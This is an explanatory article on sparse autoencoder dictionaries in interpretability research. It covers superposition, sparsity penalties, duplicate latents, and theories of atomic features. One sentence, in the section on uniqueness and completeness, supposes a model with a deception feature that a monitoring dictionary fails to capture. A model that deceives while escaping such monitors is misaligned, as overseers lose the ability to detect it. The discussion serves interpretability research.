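# Sparse Autoencoder Dictionaries and Whether Their Features Are Atomic

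## What a sparse autoencoder dictionary is and why it has more features than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually contains many more directions than the snapshot has numbers. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Korean text or the mention of a city, so that an analyst can describe the larger network's state with a short list of these names. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by dividing it into components and working out how they interact. Researchers disagree about whether the directions in a dictionary are the network's real components, as atoms are of a molecule, or only one convenient description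 among many.

### Activations, features and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, layers pass information to each other through the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this stream as a shared channel where each component reads the running vector and adds its own output to it. Some components are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process each token separately. Each neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's inner layer. In the simplest designs, a neuron's output passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

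A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a sentence mentioning a dog. Most work on dictionaries starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature *i* has direction **d**ᵢ and is present to degree *z*ᵢ, the activation is the sum *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … . A classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a feature can still depend on the text in a very complicated way, because the hypothesis requires only the last step, from feature values to activation, to be linear.

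Neurons are the obvious candidates for these directions. The ReLU acts on each coordinate of an MLP layer separately, which makes the coordinate axes special. The residual stream's axes are not special in this way, because one could rotate them and undo the rotation in the following weights without changing what the model computes. Some neurons in image models respond to one clean property, such as a curve at a certain angle, but many others do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and knowing that one has fired tells an analyst little about the input.

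### Superposition, and why rare features can share space

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions holds at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than *n* features, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference between features. If all directions have length 1, projecting the activation onto feature *i*'s direction **d**ᵢ gives *z*ᵢ plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to that feature's overlap with **d**ᵢ.

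In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the smallest case to explain why a network would store more features than it has dimensions despite that drawback. Two features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, are each present (1) with probability *p* and absent (0) otherwise, independently of each other. The network has only one number, *h*, in which to store both. If it stores them as *h* = *z*₁ − *z*₂, their directions are opposite.

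To read the features back, take ReLU(*h*) as the estimate of the first and ReLU(−*h*) as the estimate of the second. When neither is present, *h* is 0 and both estimates are 0, correctly. When only the first is present, *h* is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0; when only the second is present, they are 0 and 1. The readout fails in one case only. If both features are present they cancel, *h* is 0, and both look absent. This happens with probability *p*². Since each feature has variance *p*(1 − *p*), the share of its variance that the readout recovers is

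R² = 1 − *p*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = 1 − *p* / (1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.1 this is 0.89, at *p* = 0.01 it is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features grow rarer.

A linear readout, which can only multiply *h* by a constant and add another constant, does far worse. The variance of *h* is twice that of *z*₁, because *h* is the difference of two independent quantities with equal variance, and the covariance of *h* with *z*₁ is the variance of *z*₁. The squared correlation is therefore one half, whatever the value of *p*. Making the features rarer does not help, because a negative *h*, which concerns only the second feature, still lowers the estimate of the first. The best linear readout therefore leaves half the variance of *z*₁ unexplained, while the ReLU readout is nearly perfect. Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is missing from the activation.

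Sharing the dimension also gives a lower expected squared error than using it for only one feature, provided *p* is below one half. A network that used its one dimension for the first feature and always output zero for the second would have an error of *p*, while the shared code with the ReLU readout has an error of 2*p*².

With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller than in this head-on arrangement. Among *m* directions of unit length in *n* dimensions, some pair must have an inner product of at least √((*m* − *n*) / (*n*(*m* − 1))) in absolute value (the Welch bound). For 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.044, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. A trained network may have much larger overlaps. Even small overlaps add up when many features are active together. How many can be active at once again depends on the readout. To recover every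 combination of *k* active features, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as the square of *k*, but methods that search for a sparse solution can work with a number proportional to *k* times a logarithmic factor.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such a code by having small networks compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature mattered less to the loss than the one before. A purely linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when the features were usually present. As the researchers made the features rarer, this network began to store additional ones in overlapping directions, at first in opposed pairs like the one above and later in more elaborate arrangements. The less important features were the first to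 overlap. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but the researchers thought it very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Shi and colleagues note that if two features lie on perpendicular axes, rotating them by 45 degrees makes two neurons each respond to both features, even though the feature directions are still perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that can only fire or stay silent. Suppose that four equally common and mutually exclusive features, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the best achievable prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on A or B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. This explains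 why the team failed when they tried to build language models free of superposition by forcing very few neurons, even just one, to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, so the team turned to decomposing the activations of an ordinary model after training.

### From image patches to language models

Their tool came from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They wrote each patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are themselves small images. An algorithm learned the basis functions by minimizing the sum of two terms. One was the squared error of the reconstruction. The other penalized activity in the weights, so that a patch described by a few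 large weights had a lower penalty than one described by many moderate ones. They tried three forms of this penalty, including the absolute value of each weight, with similar results. The algorithm, trained on photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, learned small oriented edges much like the preferred stimuli of the cortical cells. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding perpendicular directions of greatest variance, yields patterns spread over the whole patch, most of which don't resemble the preferred stimuli of any known cell.

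The run in that paper used 192 basis functions for patches of 256 pixels. The algorithm also allowed more functions than pixels, and Olshausen and Field focused on that case in a sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). A code is overcomplete when it has more basis functions than the input has effective dimensions. Many combinations of functions then add up to the same patch, and the sparsity penalty selects one that uses only the functions the patch needs. Olshausen and Field concluded that, as in the two-feature example, the weights cannot be a linear function of the patch, even though the patch is a linear sum of the basis functions.

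Mathematicians meanwhile studied the same inverse problem under the name compressed sensing, which means recovering a long vector from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine these lines of work into one account of both brains and artificial networks. The connection matters because an overcomplete decomposition has to recover thousands of unknowns from a few hundred numbers, which is feasible only under the assumption that nearly all the unknowns are zero.

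### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If a network stores many rare features in overlapping directions, then a faithful list of those directions must be longer than the activation itself. This is the reason for making the dictionary overcomplete. The sparse autoencoder is a cheap way to learn such a list. For an activation **x** of *n* numbers and a dictionary of *m* latents, in the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

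**f**(**x**) = ReLU( E(**x** − **b**) + **c** )

and the decoder returns the reconstruction

**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁(**x**)**d**₁ + *f*₂(**x**)**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ(**x**)**d**ₘ.

Here E is a matrix with *m* rows, one for each latent, and **b** and **c** are learned offsets. Row *i* of E, together with its offset, determines when latent *i* fires and how strongly. The column **d**ᵢ, a vector of length 1, is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it does. The dictionary is the set of all *m* columns. Training adjusts every one of these quantities to make the loss

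‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ( *f*₁(**x**) + *f*₂(**x**) + … + *f*ₘ(**x**) )

small on average over a great many activations. The first term charges for error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for total activity (the ReLU has already removed negative values, so no absolute-value signs are necessary), and the constant λ sets the rate at which the autoencoder may buy accuracy with extra activity. Later designs use other penalties, or do away with the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

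The loss has no term for meaning or for how the rest of the network uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in leaving out the latter, because they could then use each latent's later effects to check its interpretation.

They could have used stronger algorithms. Finding the sparsest exact code for a given activation is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, but decades of work on sparse coding had produced good approximations. They chose a single encoder pass because it scales to very large datasets and because it is about as powerful as the MLP layers of the model under study. A stronger algorithm might find features that are present in the activations in some mathematical sense but that the model itself cannot access.

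### How wide to make the dictionary

Their study, from the AI company Anthropic, set the pattern for much later work. The team used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on them. The ratio of latents to dimensions, called the expansion factor, ranged from 1 to 256. The detailed analysis mostly covered one dictionary of 4,096 latents, an expansion factor of 8. Latents trained on more data looked sharper to the people who inspected them. Some latents stopped firing during training, and the team periodically reset these dead latents toward inputs the dictionary reconstructed badly.

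The study used a range of widths because the right number of features is unknown. Superposition, if it occurs, implies that there are more features than dimensions, but not how many more. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) believe that a true number exists, but in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* they describe it as unknown and probably very large. Reconstruction error can't determine the number, because a wider dictionary can generally reconstruct better, with no natural stopping point. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether a dictionary was good, as test loss does for an ordinary model, but found none that satisfied them.

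The analyst chooses the dictionary's width, which affects what it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite a case from the Anthropic study in which one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) was replaced in a wider dictionary by three latents for different kinds of base64 text. They conclude that the choice of width is subjective, and recommend trying several and using whichever suits the task. If the network has a definite set of features, though, there is a correct width that nobody yet knows; otherwise, choosing a width is more like choosing how much detail to look at.

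### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it includes all the features that are needed), and atomic (its members do not divide into smaller components). Whether a latent is atomic depends on how the network represents things, not on how people describe them. A person can split "blue square" into "blue" and "square", but a latent for blue squares fails to be atomic only if the network itself represents the color and the shape separately.

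Uniqueness, completeness and atomicity matter for different reasons. Without uniqueness, two careful analysts could decompose the same network and reach conflicting explanations of the same behavior, with nothing in the activations to decide between them. Completeness matters when an analyst wants to conclude that a feature is absent. If someone monitoring a model for deception sees no deception latent fire, the model may still have a deception feature that the dictionary lacks. Atomicity matters most for interventions and counting. Switching off a compound latent affects several features at once, and if some latents are combinations of others, the number of latents is a poor measure of how many things the network represents.

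A set of features can have some of these properties and lack others. The neurons of a layer are unique, since the architecture fixes them, and complete in the sense that together they reproduce the activation exactly. Researchers moved away from neurons because they believed neurons were not atomic. Being able to read a feature also doesn't establish uniqueness. Shi and colleagues distinguish recovering a feature's value from identifying its direction, and a dictionary can allow the value to be recovered while the direction remains undetermined.

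### Four views of the units

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Researchers have since taken firmer positions, four of which are relevant here.

Peng and colleagues hold that atomic features exist and that wider dictionaries with the right sparsity recover more of them, starting with the most common. Leask and colleagues hold that learned latents are often compounds, particularly in wide dictionaries. Their best-known example is a latent for Einstein that breaks down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

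Other researchers look for the basic units in groups of latents. Engels and colleagues argued in 2024 that some features have several dimensions and do not reduce to single directions. In a dictionary trained on the small language model GPT-2, a cluster of latents for the days of the week reconstructs activations that lie in a circle. On this view, the unit is the whole circle rather than any single latent in the cluster.

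The remaining view is that no dictionary is needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are its interpretable parts. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what makes neurons fire and what neurons contribute to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

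## How sparsity penalties limit redundant encoding

An overcomplete dictionary can describe the same activation in infinitely many ways. A plane is enough to show this. Take three vectors of length 1, each 120 degrees from the other two:

**d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−½, √3/2), **d**₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The vectors **d**₁, **d**₂ and **d**₃ sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the result unchanged. The vector (2, 0) is 2**d**₁, but it is also 3**d**₁ + **d**₂ + **d**₃, and 102**d**₁ + 100**d**₂ + 100**d**₃. A real dictionary has far more of this freedom. With 4,096 latents and 512 dimensions, it has at least 3,584 independent ways to change the coefficients without changing the weighted sum. All these codes have the same reconstruction error, so minimizing that error alone does not favor any of them.

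For (2, 0), the L1 penalty favors the code in which only **d**₁ is active. Every code for this vector has the form (2 + *t*, *t*, *t*), and *t* is at least 0 because a ReLU encoder cannot produce negative coefficients. The L1 penalty is 2 + 3*t*, which is lowest at *t* = 0. For any vector in the plane, if all three coefficients are positive, lowering them equally until the smallest reaches zero gives the same vector with a smaller penalty, so the code with the lowest penalty never uses more than two of the three vectors. Some vectors need two. For example, (1, √3) points directly away from **d**₃, and its lowest-penalty code is 2**d**₁ + 2**d**₂, with a penalty of 4, although the vector's length is only 2.

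### Duplicate latents

The three vectors in this example point in very different directions. Redundancy is harder to penalize when two latents represent the same concept. Suppose an activation has length 3 along some direction and one latent's column points exactly that way. The latent fires at 3, so the L1 penalty is 3. If an identical latent is added to the dictionary, both can fire at 1.5, or one at 1 and the other at 2, and the L1 penalty is still 3. L1 therefore does not discourage exact duplicates. L0 counts active latents, so it rises from 1 to 2 when both fire.

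L1 does discourage pairs of columns that are similar but not identical. If two columns of length 1 lie 20 degrees to either side of an activation of length 3, each latent has to fire at 3 / (2 cos 20°), about 1.60, to reconstruct it. The pair's total L1 penalty is about 3.19, compared with 3 for a single column aligned with the activation. The extra penalty shrinks quickly with the angle, and at 5 degrees it is only about 0.4%.

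L0 seems to be the better penalty, but it is hard to train with because it is a count, which changes only in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Researchers initially used L1 in its place because L1 has a slope everywhere above zero.

### Unit columns and shrinkage

L1 is an imperfect stand-in for the number of active latents because it also depends on how strongly they fire. Doubling the length of a latent's decoder column and halving its activation preserves the reconstruction but halves that latent's L1 penalty. Training could repeat this until the penalty almost vanished, without switching off any latents. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every column's length at 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes an alternative that multiplies each activation in the penalty by its column's length. Rescaling doesn't change this product, so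 it no longer lowers the penalty.

Even with columns of length 1, L1 makes latents fire too weakly. Take the activation of length 3 again, with one latent firing at *z* and λ = 1. The loss is

(3 − *z*)² + *z*.

With λ = 1, the loss (3 − *z*)² + λ*z* has derivative −2(3 − *z*) + 1, which is zero at *z* = 2.5. The loss there is 2.75, compared with 3 at the accurate value, *z* = 3. In general, a latent that should fire at *a* fires at *a* − λ/2, or not at all if *a* is below λ/2. This bias, called shrinkage, reduces strong and weak activations by the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives the example of an activation of 1 that shrinks to ½. An L0 penalty would not cause shrinkage because it adds the same λ for any positive *z*. The best positive value is then exactly 3, and switching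 the latent on lowers the loss whenever λ is less than 9.

### Gates, thresholds and fixed budgets

Several later designs aim to keep the sparsity without the shrinkage. The gated autoencoder uses a gate to turn each latent on or off and a separate calculation to set its strength, and it applies the L1 penalty only to the gate. Because the gate's on/off output has no useful slope for training, the penalty uses the positive part of the gate's input. Another loss term trains these positive values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. The gate and the strength calculation share their encoder directions and differ only in scale and offset.

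On the neurons of a one-layer language model, the gated design removed shrinkage almost entirely. However, when the researchers froze an ordinary autoencoder's directions and corrected only the strengths of its latents, they got just a small part of the gated design's improvement, so shrinkage was the smaller part of L1's damage. L1 had evidently also led training to worse directions, which matters more here because the directions are the supposed features.

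In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalize L0 directly. They use an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. The latent outputs zero for values below the threshold and passes values above it through unchanged. A tiny change in the threshold usually has no effect on a single activation, but over many activations a higher threshold switches the latent off slightly more often. Each time, this lowers the penalty by λ and removes the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. They estimate how the average loss changes with the threshold, using the inputs whose values fall in a narrow window around it. The L0 penalty adjusts only the thresholds, so the encoder directions and the dictionary learn from reconstruction error alone.

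The TopK design has no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) keep the *k* largest latent values on each input, set the rest to zero, and train on squared error. This fixes L0 in advance, whereas an L1 penalty requires a search for the λ that produces the desired L0. But almost every input gets exactly *k* latents, even if it needs fewer, so a duplicate latent can fill a spare place without being penalized.

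Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch. From *n* inputs they keep the *n* × *k* largest latent values, however these are distributed across the inputs. Their trained autoencoder used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs that used few latents were start-of-text markers, whose activations contain little information. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of a sparsity penalty weight, which TopK sets separately for each input and BatchTopK sets once for the batch. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the code for one input no longer depends on the others in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

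| Design | What training constrains | Cost of an identical latent that fires alongside the original |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Total activation on each input | None |
| Gated | Total of the gate values on each input, but not the strengths | None |
| JumpReLU with L0 | Number of active latents on each input | λ on every input where both fire |
| TopK | Number of active latents, fixed at *k* for each input | One of the input's *k* places |
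| BatchTopK | Number of active latents, averaging *k* over a batch | One of the batch's *n* × *k* places |

### Duplicates that fire on different inputs

None of these constraints applies to duplicates that never fire together. Suppose that 100 inputs contain the same concept, each with length 3 along the same direction. If one latent covers them all, the total L1 penalty is 300 and the total count of active latents is 100. If that latent covers only 50 inputs and an identical one covers the other 50, both totals and the reconstructions are the same. A sparsity penalty is added up input by input, so it discourages two latents from representing a concept together but not from dividing the inputs between them. This is also true of BatchTopK, which compares inputs but limits only the total number of activations in the batch, not the number of different latents that produce them.

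Two latents with the same decoder column can fire on different inputs because their encoder rows can differ. For example, the three latents that Bricken and colleagues found for base64 text had similar decoder columns, but their encoder rows pointed further apart, which kept each latent from firing on the others' inputs.

If a concept's activations differ even slightly in direction, splitting them between two latents lowers the training loss. Suppose 50 of the activations lie 20 degrees to one side of the concept's direction and 50 lie 20 degrees to the other. A single column down the middle leaves a squared error of at least 1.05 on each input. Two columns, one for each group, can reconstruct every input exactly with one active latent. With λ = 1 and the shrinkage it causes, adding the second column reduces the loss per input from 3.62 to 2.75. The split may be correct if the network represents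 two things here, but if it represents one concept whose activations vary with context, the dictionary now contains that concept twice. The loss is the same in both cases. Per-input penalties can also favor one latent for a combination of concepts over a separate latent for each.

Gao and colleagues point out that with an infinitely wide dictionary and *k* = 1, every possible activation could have its own latent. The code would be as sparse as possible and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the dictionary would have no structure. A better score on sparsity and reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a less redundant dictionary.

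### Measuring similarity between columns

Detecting this kind of redundancy requires comparing latents with each other. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between their dictionary columns, which is 1 for columns pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. One finds each column's highest similarity to any other column, then averages these maximums over the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) instead averages the absolute similarity over all pairs, and in toy models finds that this average is lowest when L0 matches the true number of active features. Duplicates barely change the all-pairs average. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents where each had one exact duplicate, the average maximum would be 1, but the duplicate would be only one of the 65,535 comparisons for each column in the all-pairs average.

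Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, turn the average maximum into a training penalty. (The name is short for orthogonal sparse autoencoder.) They start from BatchTopK and add to the loss

γ × the average over latents *i* of ( max over *j* ≠ *i* of cos(**d**ᵢ, **d**ⱼ) )².

Comparing all pairs at every step would be too slow, so OrtSAE shuffles the latents into random blocks of 8,192 and compares only within blocks. The penalty doesn't apply to two similar columns while they are in different blocks, but the shuffling eventually puts them in the same one. The paper gives an example of the overlap this is meant to remove. A BatchTopK latent fires only on the word "Queen", but its column also contains a more general concept, since it is close to the weighted sum of two OrtSAE columns, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty in general.

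*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains a TopK autoencoder with a penalty on the squared overlaps between all pairs of columns, so that intervening on one latent interferes less with the others. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) pushes each latent's encoder row to be perpendicular to the other latents' decoder columns, to avoid having several latents for one concept, such as "dog".

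### Penalizing a divided concept

OrtSAE's penalty depends only on the columns, not on when the latents fire. *C2R* (cross-sample consistency regularization; Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both. For each latent, it finds the other latent with the most similar column and collects each one's activations over the whole batch into a vector. It adds the lengths of the two vectors and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the columns, or by zero if the similarity is negative. It then averages the result over all latents.

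Unlike L1, this term is larger when two latents divide the 100 inputs between them. If one latent covers all the inputs at strength 3, its vector has length √(100 × 3²) = 30, and the inactive duplicate adds 0. If each latent covers 50 inputs, each vector has length √(50 × 3²), about 21.2, and the sum is 42.4. If both latents fire at 1.5 on every input, the sum is 15 + 15 = 30, the same as for a single latent, so this term does not discourage duplicates that fire together. The main version of C2R uses BatchTopK, which already limits such duplicates.

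Because of the multiplier, the C2R penalty is almost zero for unrelated latents, whose columns are nearly perpendicular. When Jin and colleagues removed the multiplier, a score for how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844, where 1 means no change in the predictions. Training can lower the penalty on a pair of latents by shifting their activity to one of them or by increasing the angle between their columns. C2R pushes columns apart less strongly when their latents rarely fire, whereas OrtSAE pushes them apart regardless of activity.

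Both groups trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The comparison of their average maximum similarities also includes a Matryoshka autoencoder, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation by itself.

| Design | Korznikov and colleagues, layer 20, 70 active latents | Jin and colleagues, layer 12, 100 active latents, mean of five runs |
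|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.549 | – |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.333 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.187 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| C2R | – | 0.099 |

The L1 dictionary has the most similar columns, as expected, because L1 adds no penalty for exact duplicates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the BatchTopK autoencoder also had a loss term to revive dead latents. In a separate run, Jin and colleagues found almost no difference between setting the sparsity budget per input (TopK, 0.331) and per batch (BatchTopK, 0.332).

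The new penalties reduce reconstruction quality only slightly. OrtSAE's explained variance was 0.836, compared with 0.843 for BatchTopK and 0.811 for Matryoshka, and it took 4% to 11% longer to train than BatchTopK. When Korznikov and colleagues compared the OrtSAE and BatchTopK dictionaries column by column, about 9% of OrtSAE's columns had no counterpart in the other dictionary with a similarity of 0.2 or more, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's. They take this as a sign that OrtSAE finds new features, but some of those columns may be unused, since Jin and colleagues found that 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.06% of BatchTopK's.

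The similarity scores are also weaker evidence than they look. OrtSAE and C2R are trained to minimize nearly the same quantity the table reports, so a low value mainly confirms that the optimization worked. A dictionary can also score low without having learned anything. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, 65,536 random directions would have an average maximum similarity of about 0.09, lower than any trained dictionary in the table.

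Jin and colleagues tested more directly for splitting, where several latents share one concept, by counting how many latents it takes to detect a word's first letter. BatchTopK needed 1.10 latents per letter on average and C2R 1.04, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Qwen3-8B, a larger model, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, OrtSAE and C2R all needed 1.12. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the number fell from 1.35 with BatchTopK to 1.27 with both OrtSAE and C2R. First letters are a narrow test, and by this count BatchTopK dictionaries already had little splitting.

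C2R's theoretical guarantee is also conditional. In a model with one general and one narrower latent, the penalty pushes the shared concept back to the general latent only if the narrower one has already taken more than a threshold fraction of it. Below that threshold, the penalty pushes the concept toward the narrower latent. The threshold depends on how active the general latent is elsewhere, and at the median level of that activity in the trained dictionaries, it is about 10%. Of the pairs the researchers checked, 88.1% met the condition.

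Both methods treat similar columns as redundant, but superposition makes distinct features overlap too, and related ones may overlap substantially. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. They chose the strongest penalty that left reconstruction intact. Doubling it lowered average similarity further, from 0.099 to 0.078, but also lowered the score for preserved predictions from 0.963 to 0.952.

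## The case that atomic features exist and larger dictionaries recover them

When Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionary in 2023, three latents for base64 text replaced one. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the team decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. The team had not been looking for this distinction, so the wider dictionary seemed to have revealed something about the model rather than split one concept arbitrarily.

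The team conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited width would return an idealized set of "true features". In this picture, these features form clusters of similar directions, and a dictionary that is too narrow covers each cluster with fewer, less specific latents. If so, choosing the right width matters less than it seems, because a narrow dictionary is a summary of a wide one.

The conjecture left unclear whether a wide enough dictionary would keep broad features. If the true features are the most specific ones, a general base64 latent is only an approximation that would disappear in a wide enough dictionary. That would fit the usual account of splitting, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry". In October 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed a different, more precise version, in which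 atomic features exist at every level of generality and a wide enough dictionary with suitable sparsity recovers "math" as well as "algebra".

### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

Their theory rests on one postulate, a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. Let *f*(*x*) be the activation for input *x*, a vector of *n* numbers. The postulate is that there are *M* directions **a**₁, …, **a**_M of length 1, and *M* features *z*₁, …, *z*_M, such that for every input

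*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)**a**₁ + *z*₂(*x*)**a**₂ + … + *z*_M(*x*)**a**_M = A*z*(*x*).

These are the atomic directions and atomic features, or atoms for short. Features are never negative, and at most *K* are active on any input. The directions must also be well separated, meaning that for some constant γ > 0, ‖A*v*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖ for every vector *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries. Two codes with at most *K* active features each can differ in at most 2*K* places, so this condition prevents different codes from producing the same activation.

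The condition still allows a great many atoms, because random directions meet it with high probability once *n* exceeds some multiple of log *M*. In an earlier paper, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the same three researchers showed that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers can read them only linearly.

The first theorem also needs the inputs to be rich. For every choice of *K* atoms, there must be inputs on which exactly those atoms are active, in proportions too varied to fit into any finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Suppose that a rival dictionary with *m* columns also reproduces every activation exactly, using at most *k* columns at a time. The theorem states that the rival is identical to the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of its columns, if any of these conditions holds:

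- *k* < *K*
- *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*
- *m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*

So no exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than *K* latents, and one with fewer than *M* columns must use at least 2*K* latents on some input. To prove the second claim, Peng and colleagues write each atom as a combination of the other dictionary's columns. If *k* is below 2*K*, they can pair each atom with a different column from its combination, so the other dictionary must have at least *M* columns.

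For almost every choice of atomic directions, the cost of a smaller dictionary is much higher than a doubling. As long as the rival still has more columns than dimensions, it needs

*k* ≥ 1 + (*n* − 1)(*M* − *m*)/*M*.

In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10% smaller than the atomic one would need more than 300 latents for at least one input. The team proved restricted versions of their theorems, used AI to prove the final statements, and verified them in the proof checker Lean.

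The theorem shows that atoms are unique if the postulate and the richness condition hold, but it does not show that they exist. Peng and colleagues remark that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate. The richness condition is hard to satisfy because it requires every combination of *K* atoms to occur, however odd. The theorem also does not rule out an exact dictionary with *M* or more columns that uses more than *K* of them at a time.

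In this theory, a feature is "atomic" if it belongs to the unique efficient dictionary. An atomic feature need not be conceptually simple and may represent something as specific as hash browns. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word differently. It rejects neurons as fundamental units. It also rejects dictionary features, because their reconstruction is unreliable and they are unstable, and defines its own atoms with a modified inner product.

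### What an undersized dictionary should contain

Real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than there are atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues argue that such a dictionary need not fill its limited space with mixtures. They compare it to describing the view from a window with a small vocabulary and few words. If a tree always stands beside a sidewalk, the single word "sidewalktree" saves space. But if trees and sidewalks often appear separately, "tree" and "sidewalk" are the better entries, because describing a tree on its own with "sidewalktree" requires a second word, "nosidewalk".

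Their second theorem, the recovery principle, makes this exact. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that atom *i* is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. Define the tail

*T*(*m*) = *p*ₘ₊₁ + *p*ₘ₊₂ + … + *p*_M,

which is the average number of active atoms that a dictionary of the *m* most common ones would miss. Now take any dictionary with *m* well-separated columns and at most *K* active latents, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. For any accuracy η below 1 there is a constant *C*, which does not depend on *m* or *M*, such that the dictionary recovers every atom with

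*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*).

An atom is recovered if some latent's column has a cosine similarity above η with **a**ᵢ and the latent, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs as the atom. The second condition requires an F1 score above η. F1 combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the atom's occurrences on which the latent fires.

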